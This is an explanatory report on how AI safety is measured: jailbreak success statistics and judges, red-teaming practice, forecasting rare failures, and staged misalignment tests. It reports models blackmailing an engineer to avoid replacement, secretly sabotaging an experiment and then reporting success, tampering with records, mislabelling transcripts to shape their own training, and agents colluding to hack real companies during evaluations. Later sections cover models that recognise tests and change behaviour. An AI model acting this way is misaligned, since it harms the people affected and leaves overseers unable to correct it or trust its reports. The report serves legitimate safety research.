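The number of requests that succeed at least once over repeated tries also depends on how the chances of success are spread across requests. Suppose 100 requests have an average success probability of 1%. If each has exactly 1%, about 63 will succeed at least once in 100 tries. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, only one will succeed, however many tries are made. A test with one try per request can't distinguish these cases.

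Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar in Llama 2 models when they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The share of requests that succeeded on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance of succeeding to others that had almost none before.

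Differences in the number of tries can make one attack look better than another. In a 2023 paper that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, with 392 tries per request, and 31% for a rival, with one try per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one. They also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature and without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

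The judge, which decides whether a reply counts as a success, can matter more than the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and compared three judges. One judge counted any reply without stock refusal phrases as a success. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third, the language model Qwen3-30B, scored how specific and convincing each reply was. The table shows three of the attacks and a separate experiment that sent Llama 2 the same requests unaltered.

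| Test | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Attack B | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Attack C | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unaltered requests, one reply each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unaltered requests, 100 replies each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Attack A ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies to it and found that 31 restated the request instead of answering it. The classifier rejected every reply to attack B, so it was not simply more lenient than Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the judges against independent human labels, so the table doesn't show which of them was right. An informal reading of the 100-reply experiment put the true rate at about 42%.

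The last two rows also show that a single refusal proves little. If every request had the same chance of success, a chance of about 0.7% per reply would produce the 50% in the last row. A test with one reply to each of the 50 requests would then find no successes about 70% of the time.

More tries also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a successful attack. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies and graded 100 independent harmless replies for each goal, it would report at least one false success for about 63% of goals.

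In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on one model. The first attack scored 32% with one reply per request, and the second scored 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five replies, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The change also left the second attack with fewer starting points for its search, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers did not repeat the experiment to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

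### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and measure them accurately. The first condition rules out comparing an attack that gets one try with an attack that gets 392. To meet it, researchers have to state the attackers' goals, the resources they can use and what counts as success.

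Using the same judge for two systems does not guarantee an accurate comparison. Suppose each system gives a harmful reply to half of all attacks, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. For the first system, the judge recognises 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The first system appears safer by 14 percentage points, although the two are equally unsafe.

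A model can get a high attack success rate by giving helpful answers to requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which no policy plausibly forbids a model to explain. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy.

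If both conditions hold, researchers can say that one system resists a certain kind of attacker better than another. They still can't say how often either system will cause harm, because the test requests are not a sample of what users ask.

### Where the requests come from

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners about how they build and use red-teaming datasets. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts and wanted to cover as much of it as they could.

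People who reuse a dataset usually also adopt its definition of harm. One practitioner had removed 100 copyright prompts because he disagreed with their labels, but most rarely questioned the categories they inherited. Some complained that many prompts in popular datasets, including AdvBench, were rewordings of one another. Such repetition also affects the success rate, because if ten prompts ask for the same thing, a model that gives in to one may give in to all ten. Nguyen and colleagues took their 50 requests from AdvBench, but they used a version without near-duplicates.

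Nineteen of the 22 practitioners worked only with single prompts and replies. Real users hold conversations, and one practitioner explained that a model may refuse a direct request but comply after several turns in which the user hides the purpose. The practitioners also tended to assess risk for a generic user, without considering, for example, whether a reply might be more dangerous to a child. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that such datasets leave out the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user.

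These findings mostly describe academic work. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. Companies' own red teams may work differently, but outsiders have little way of knowing. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) notes that much of what the public knows about such teams comes from the companies' promotional material.

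### From a bypassed safeguard to a crime

To turn red-team results into an estimate of harm, a developer needs to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how long they will keep trying, and how much the model's help will improve their chances. The following invented example concerns 1,000 people a year who want help with a fraud.

| Time before giving up | People | Share who get past the safeguards | Number who do |
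|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| 10 hours | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| 100 hours | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 8.6% | 86 |

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a fraud each year and only 8.6% of them get a model to help. A red team whose members each worked for 100 hours might still report a success rate of 50%. If the model's help raises the chance of completing the fraud from 2% to 5%, the 86 people who get help commit about 2.6 additional frauds a year. If one of them posts a working method online and everybody uses it, all 1,000 get help and the number rises to 30. This could happen even if the red team's measurements were accurate when it made them.

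*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could make this kind of estimate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and red-team members record how many they get answered as they spend more time evading the safeguards. The developer adds time for obstacles it tests separately, such as having to open a new account after a ban.

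The developer then estimates how a novice's chance of causing harm grows with the time spent, and how much time novices are willing to spend. It makes these estimates with and without the AI assistant, and the difference in risk is what the assistant adds. Safeguards can reduce this added risk without stopping everyone, because evading them takes time. If evading them takes more time than the assistant would save, a rational criminal has no reason to try.

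Much of this depends on expert judgement, since nobody has good data on how long would-be criminals persist. Clymer and colleagues also say the developer must show that the test requests are representative of what people pursuing this kind of harm would ask, and that the model behaves in the test as it does in deployment. The safeguards and the red team can differ from the real ones, as long as any difference makes the estimate too high. For example, the tested safeguards can be weaker than the deployed ones, and the red team should on average be more competent than novice criminals.

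Because attackers learn from one another, Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release and to watch social media and black markets for new methods. The developer forecasts the risk a month ahead, assuming it could fix a problem or restrict access within that time.

A successful jailbreak may also produce poor answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this as the share of a model's usual accuracy lost to the jailbreak. If an unrestricted model answers 80% of questions correctly and a jailbroken one answers 60%, the tax is 25%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that this loss shrinks substantially as models become more capable, so it is less reassuring than it used to be.

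### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are so rare that a test will probably miss them, but a widely used model will still produce them. If one reply in ten million is dangerous, a test with 10,000 replies has a 0.1% chance of including one, while a billion replies in deployment would include about 100.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. Their method uses a query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a dangerous reply. This chance can be measured even if the query hasn't yet produced one. The highest elicitation probability tends to be higher in a larger set of queries, and Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a regular pattern as the set grows.

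Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of success, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-ten-thousand (10⁻⁴) chance. Multiplying the number of queries by ten then reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of the 100,000 queries would succeed about once in 60 tries, although a test of 1,000 queries, with one reply each, would probably have found no successful attacks.

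The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then fit a straight line and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests the line should be straight for many distributions, but only far enough into the tail.

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with results from much larger ones. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a range of sample sizes, some as small as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were that close. The average error was still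 about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full replies and looked for a keyword that indicated harmful content, and the method still worked fairly well.

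The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The experiments met this assumption because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could draw test queries from past usage or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model. The researchers also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas a developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

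Other researchers have looked for more efficient ways to measure small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that some queries produce a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more samples, and presents a method that needs 5% as many samples as plain repetition. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with failures as rare as one in a billion, but warns that a change in the inputs during deployment can make them much more common.

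Automated red-teaming finds rare failures faster by concentrating on prompts that already seem to work. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this changes the distribution of prompts, so the share of failures no longer estimates a probability. Their method keeps track of the change. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, creates similar prompts whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeats the process. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts, and half of the final prompts produce replies above the threshold for dangerous behavior, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05%.

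That figure is the probability of failure on a randomly generated prompt, and the generator is a mathematical construction that does not imitate users. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how common a failure is in deployment. The results varied substantially with the generator they used.

### Red-teaming as fault-finding

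Red-teamers can reply that they never meant to estimate a rate. The term "red-teaming" comes from American military exercises in which some soldiers played the enemy to find weaknesses in a defence. Gillespie and colleagues mention an older parallel in the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. He was not expected to raise a representative sample of objections. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red-teaming from their criticism when it serves as an "existence proof", an example showing that a system can misbehave.

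This is a good defence, and it lets red-teamers use prompts that no ordinary user would write and drop approaches that aren't working. They still have to check that the fault is real, because an automated judge may be wrong about that. They also need to test the system with the safeguards it will have in deployment, or show that the fault survives when those are added. Finally, they need to record enough detail for someone else to reproduce the fault and repair it.

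Finding failures and estimating how often they occur can require different tests. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to choose which prompts to retry after a first round of testing, to find failures that round missed. Someone estimating a failure rate would have to correct for this selection, because it favours prompts that are likely to fail.

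Developers still need to know roughly how often faults occur when they decide which to repair first. According to Jones and colleagues, a search that optimises prompts can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. One example of a catastrophic failure may be reason enough to act, but how much a mildly offensive reply matters depends on whether ten or ten million users a year will see it.

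After a repair, a developer can rerun the old attacks with the same number of tries and the same judge. If the success rate falls from 40% to 2%, that is good evidence that the repair works against those attacks, but much weaker evidence that it will work against people who look for new ones.

The defence does not cover using red-teaming to reassure the public. Gillespie and colleagues report that companies often advertise new products as red-teamed, and that some critics call the practice "security theater". Suppose a company announces that its red team found 40 faults in 1,000 hours, all since repaired. Customers have learned that 40 faults are probably gone, but to judge how many remain they would need other information, such as how many of the 40 the team found in its last hundred hours.

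## What staged misbehaviour shows about real use

Most jailbreak tests measure whether a model will do something harmful when a user asks. Developers also want to know whether a model would cause harm nobody asked for, for example because it helps the model finish a task. Waiting for this to happen in real use would be slow and possibly dangerous, so researchers invent a situation that gives the model a motive and an opportunity, and watch what it does.

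### The blackmail experiment

A well-known example is Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and others. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that the company first tried the central scene on its own Claude Opus 4. The researchers placed the model in a fictional company, where it learned from internal emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an extramarital affair. They encouraged it to think about the long-term consequences of its actions. They designed the scene to leave it only two real options, accepting the replacement or attempting blackmail.

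The study then tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenes. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme scene, a model could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models were willing to do this when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their assigned goal and the executive's plans. Anthropic called this scene "extremely contrived".

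The researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas a real deployment would usually offer other options, such as raising the problem with someone. But they also thought the artificial setting might lead them to underestimate how common the behaviour is in the real world, as Uuk and colleagues note.

The 96% figure supports a narrow claim about this model in this scene. Even if the scene were perfectly realistic, the figure would be a poor guide to how often the model blackmails people in real use. Suppose such a scene arises in one of every ten million agent sessions, and the model blackmails someone in 96% of the sessions where it does. That makes about one case per ten million sessions. If milder conflicts arise in one session in a hundred, and the model makes threats in only 0.01% of those, they produce about ten times as many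 cases. The study didn't measure how often either kind of conflict arises, or what models do in the milder kind.

### Does the scene force the result?

Critics object that a model given a goal, an obstacle and only one way around it may just be solving the puzzle in front of it. Uuk and colleagues raise this objection to treating the blackmail study as evidence of self-preservation. They add that some models reasoned about what was good for the organisation, not about their own survival. They also cite a paper by Summerfield and others that compares research on AI scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s. The worry is that researchers will see human-like strategy in behaviour that has a simpler explanation.

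One reply is that the models could have harmlessly accepted replacement but mostly didn't. Newer Claude models do accept it. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation. If one model blackmails the engineer and another doesn't in the same scene, the scene can't fully explain the blackmail. The older models must have had some disposition that the scene brought out.

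In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the older models misbehaved because they treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted like the AI characters in fiction in their training data. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and had not taught the models how to behave as agents with tools. In a scene about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the assistant had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

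If this explanation is right, the blackmail was partly a performance, but an agent that mistakes a tense set of emails for fiction can still send a threat to a real engineer. The explanation also suggests that the risk in deployment depends on how closely a real situation resembles a story about a dangerous AI.

### A better score on the same test

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to train the misbehaviour away. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across three staged tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

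| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the staged tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenes in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenes in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many scenes with explanations | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users about ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last two models scored nearly the same, but the one trained on advice behaved better in a broader automated assessment. It also needed only 3 million tokens of training data, compared with about 85 million for the other. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on scenes like those in the test can suppress misbehaviour in the test without reducing it much elsewhere. Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenes. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations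 far from its training.

A staged test therefore loses value as evidence once a developer has trained on similar scenes. Someone who saw only the two scores of 1% could not tell which model would behave better in a new situation. The broader assessment is a better guide, though it also consists of tests rather than real use.

### New scenes for newer models

Since newer models do well on the old scenarios, researchers have looked for others. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios, had an automated auditor play them out with recent models, and read the transcripts for serious failures. When they found one, they ran that scenario 20 times with each model and had GPT-5.5 classify the results.

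In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to a training experiment that would remove some of a model's capacity for introspection, and the project lead overrules the agent. In the run the researchers describe in most detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so it would have no effect, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the lead asked direct questions. In another scenario, the founder of a failed start-up wants to hide a payment to himself from investors. In a third, a company publishes a misleading safety result and ignores the agent's internal complaints.

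| Scenario | Behaviour counted | Runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed experiment | Secretly interfering with it | Gemini 3.1 Pro 11, Kimi K2.6 1, ten other models 0 |
| Hidden payment | Tampering with company records | DeepSeek V4 20, Grok 4.3 19, GPT-5.5 13, Claude Opus 4.8 1, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0 (selected models) |
| Misleading safety result | Sending confidential information outside | Claude Opus 4.7 3, six models 1 each, six models 0 |

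Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. They adjusted the first scenario mainly while testing Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's zero may only mean that nobody looked for a version that would make it misbehave. The results also depend heavily on a scenario's details. Claude Opus 4.5 disclosed information more often in earlier versions of the third scenario, which had a more active human go-between, but never did so in the final version. With only 20 runs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

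A model may not have one stable tendency, even within a single scenario. In some runs of the start-up scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder mislead investors. In others it refused, and in at least one it warned the investors from his laptop after he told it to stop. A score for record-tampering leaves out that last failure, which could matter as much to someone who gives an agent access to private files.

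Lynch and colleagues obtained stronger evidence from a simpler task, in which models acted as automated judges, whose labels can determine what goes into training. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of cases. When the prompt instead stated that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used this way, its error rate fell to 17%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

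Because the transcripts stayed the same, the stated consequence must have caused the difference. The test closely resembles real use, since an AI judge's job is to read a transcript and return a label, but it isn't a random sample of that work. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, and real prompts may not specify how the labels will be used. Without such a statement, Mythos Preview was wrong 28% of the time, apparently for other reasons, such as a loose definition of compliance. A stricter definition reduced its errors in the original condition to 7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label.

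The researchers first noticed the problem during their ordinary auditing work, when a Claude model mislabelled transcripts, and later designed an experiment to study it. A case from public use also resembles the blackmail scene. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This case shows that such behaviour can happen in real use, but it doesn't show how often.

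### Nineteen studies, rated for validity

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is one of the 19 studies in Uuk and colleagues' review of the evidence that humans could lose control of AI. The reviewers listed eight properties that could contribute to such a loss of control and judged how well the studies supported each one. Some studies covered several properties, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 19.

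| Property | Meaning | Studies | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that suited training but not later use | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flaw in how success is rewarded | 2 | Weakly plausible |
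| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing about itself and its circumstances, and using that knowledge | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" here means that the evidence points towards the property but has notable flaws, not that the property is unlikely. The judgement on replication is "speculative" because the two studies disagree.

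The 19 studies yielded 25 study-property pairings. Uuk and colleagues rated each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". They rated construct validity as reasonable in seven pairings and content validity (coverage of the whole property) as reasonable in one. They rated external validity as "proceed with caution" in 24 pairings and "insufficient" in the remaining one, which concerned models that deliberately underperform.

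Nearly all of these scores fall in the middle category, so they don't distinguish much between studies. The blackmail study tested 16 models and another study focused on one model family, yet both got a "caution" for external validity. The rules for combining scores also let a study receive the strongest verdict with only two reasonable scores out of three. The only study to do so found that models failed tests of situational awareness, and its external validity score was one of the 24 "cautions". Its verdict of "highly implausible" is therefore better supported for the models it tested than for models in use.

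All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores. They gave three different answers only once, on whether *Agentic Misalignment* measures strategic deception. One thought its construct validity was reasonable, one advised caution, and one considered it insufficient. This is the same dispute as whether the scene forces the result, and the scoring rules didn't settle it. A common measure that corrects for chance put agreement at 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is lower than the scale's wide middle category might suggest, though a measure better suited to such lopsided ratings gave 0.67.

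The choice of studies also affects the conclusions. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly by influence, and those with alarming results tend to attract more attention than those that find nothing. They point out that even the studies they selected provided only weak support.

Replication best illustrates their claim that high external validity may be out of reach for the most dangerous behaviours. A fully realistic test would let a model copy itself to outside servers, pay for them and evade people trying to shut it down. Containing the model safely would remove some of the obstacles and opportunities that researchers want to study. The argument is convincing for this kind of realism, but the external validity score also depends on whether researchers tested several kinds of model, varied their prompts and checked whether the models recognised the test. Researchers can do all of this responsibly,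 so the limit on realism doesn't excuse most of the current shortfall.

Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic test environments and better reporting of incidents after release. They acknowledge that reporting has limits too, because people might not detect the worst incidents or be able to undo them.

### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, several tests became more realistic than intended. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a particular weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated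 and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards for the test.

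Wijk and colleagues trace the attack to the test. An estimated 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym programs could not be exploited in the required way, and agents given those programs looked for other ways to pass. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by other means. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed with answers they already had.

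Customers don't grade their agents the way the benchmark does, but they do give them tasks that can't be done as specified, and many check the results automatically. The break-in may therefore not be just an artefact of the benchmark. The hypothetical coding agent that rewrites an impossible check would be acting for much the same reason. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, so a clearer instruction might not have stopped them.

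Other features of the test were less typical of ordinary use. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, and thousands ran in parallel. Most customers don't run agents at that scale, but a large company might.

For estimating how often such an attack begins, the incident is closer to one observation than to 700, because the 700 attackers did not decide independently. A few agents made the early discoveries, and over 90% of the agents active on the shared message board during the attack joined in. The attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents, but that share is not a rate of such attacks.

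The account of the agents' motives has weaknesses too. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They caught it making mistakes and accepting the agents' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded two questions from the investigation: how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should cover both. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot".

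The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The earliest incident happened in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation.

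That mistake makes the incidents different from the one at Hugging Face. A model that attacks a real company while believing it is fictional is doing the task it was given. The harm is real, but the attack by itself is poor evidence that the model would knowingly break into a company. The model's behaviour once it has reason to think the target is real is better evidence of its propensities. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, writes that the three models behaved differently at that point, so even models from one developer may have different tendencies.

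Anthropic found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs, or about one per 47,000 runs. This rate is not an estimate of the risk in deployment, because a model without internet access cannot enter a real system, however it is disposed to behave. For an agent with internet access, the relevant rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of runs in which the model could have reached a real target. There may have been far fewer than 141,006 such runs.

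## Models that recognise a test

The Claude models that broke into three companies mistook real systems for a simulation. Researchers worry more about models that correctly recognise a test and then behave differently than they would in real use. They call this recognition "evaluation awareness", a term that doesn't imply the model is conscious. Psychologists encountered a similar problem with human subjects long before.

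### Subjects who want the experiment to work

Orne (1962) argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that people in experiments try to work out what the experimenter hopes to find and help to produce it, often without realising it. When an experimenter asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically asked why, whereas those who had first agreed to take part in a brief experiment asked where to do them.

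Orne's team also looked for a task so pointless that subjects would refuse it. They gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and took away the subject's watch. The subjects kept working until the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, a card told subjects to tear up every finished sheet and start the next, and they still went on for hours. When asked later, subjects said they had taken the task for a test of endurance or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group.

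Orne called the cues that let subjects guess what an experiment is about its "demand characteristics". To measure their effect, his team copied the procedures of sensory deprivation research but left out the deprivation. Subjects in two groups each spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a panic button, while the other had no button and believed it was a control group. On 13 of 14 measures, the groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted, so the button and the forms may explain some of what researchers had attributed to deprivation.

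Asking subjects afterwards whether they saw through an experiment doesn't reliably show whether they did. They know that admitting it could spoil their data, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose the data, so neither pursues the question. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance".

Developers train models towards answers they approve of, so signs that a scenario is a test may also indicate which answer will pass. The model need not care whether the experiment succeeds for this to affect its answer. A developer hoping for a clean result has the same reason as Orne's experimenters to avoid checking closely whether the test was recognised.

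### Telling a test from real use

A model may be able to distinguish a test from real use when asked, its output may mention being tested even when no one asks, and its behaviour may change because it recognises the test. These are separate findings, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The simplest way to study whether models recognise a test is to show them a transcript and ask where it came from. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Needham's team found models can tell tests from real use reasonably well, and that their judgements correlate strongly with people's. Typical giveaways were the vocabulary of testing, a tool for submitting answers, and unusually formal exchanges.

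Asking a model whether it is being tested is itself a cue, a drawback Orne saw in his own interviews. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues therefore examined the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained probes, simple detectors that each measure one direction in the activations, to distinguish testing from deployment. The probe they relied on scored a test prompt higher than a deployment prompt about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier using only prompt length scored 58%. The 82% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same data to choose the best of 80 layers.

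They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that other researchers had written to study deception. It classed every insider-trading prompt as a test, along with 94% of the prompts about deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of a set of short, plainly described situations. This suggests that the model represents many safety tests as artificial. But the probe also misclassified some real users' maths questions as tests. These questions resemble benchmark problems, so the probe may partly be detecting style. Also, finding a difference in the activations doesn't show that the model uses that difference.

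### Remarks nobody asked for

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* shows that a model can remark on being tested more often than earlier models without being better at detecting tests. AISI tested an early version of the model in invented scenarios, many of them about its own replacement. The model made unprompted comments about being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when AISI asked it to distinguish tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the ability was already there and training made it more prominent.

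How often a model remarks that it is being tested depends heavily on the test, so a single "awareness rate" means little unless the test is specified. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of its runs with Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's automated audits, the model refused or objected on the grounds that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts. In one set of scenarios built to tempt it, it mentioned a test more than 80% of the time.

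Later models have not reversed the trend. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more often than its predecessors. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo found its highest rate of evaluation awareness yet in Meta's Muse Spark, which named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions in some of them, so recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

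Anthropic has sometimes discounted its own results because a model recognised the test. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that these were tests, and Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in real situations. The perfect scores that Anthropic reports on the blackmail test for Haiku 4.5 and its successors should be doubted for the same reason.

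### Does recognition change behaviour?

Anthropic observed that models rarely do anything harmful when they say they are being tested. Recognising the test may restrain them, or the scenarios they recognise as tests may be ones in which they would have behaved well anyway. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to vary whether a model recognises the test while keeping the scenario the same.

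*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, and inserting reasoning about being tested reduced it.

Anthropic researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs of sentences, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one, and took the difference between the resulting activations as a direction. They found other directions by looking for internal features that respond to fake or fictional content. While the model worked through a scene, they pushed its activations opposite to these directions, a technique called steering.

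| Staged scenes | Replies that mention a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, most effective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 "honeypots" (scenes with a tempting opportunity) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 scenes about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Scenes about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

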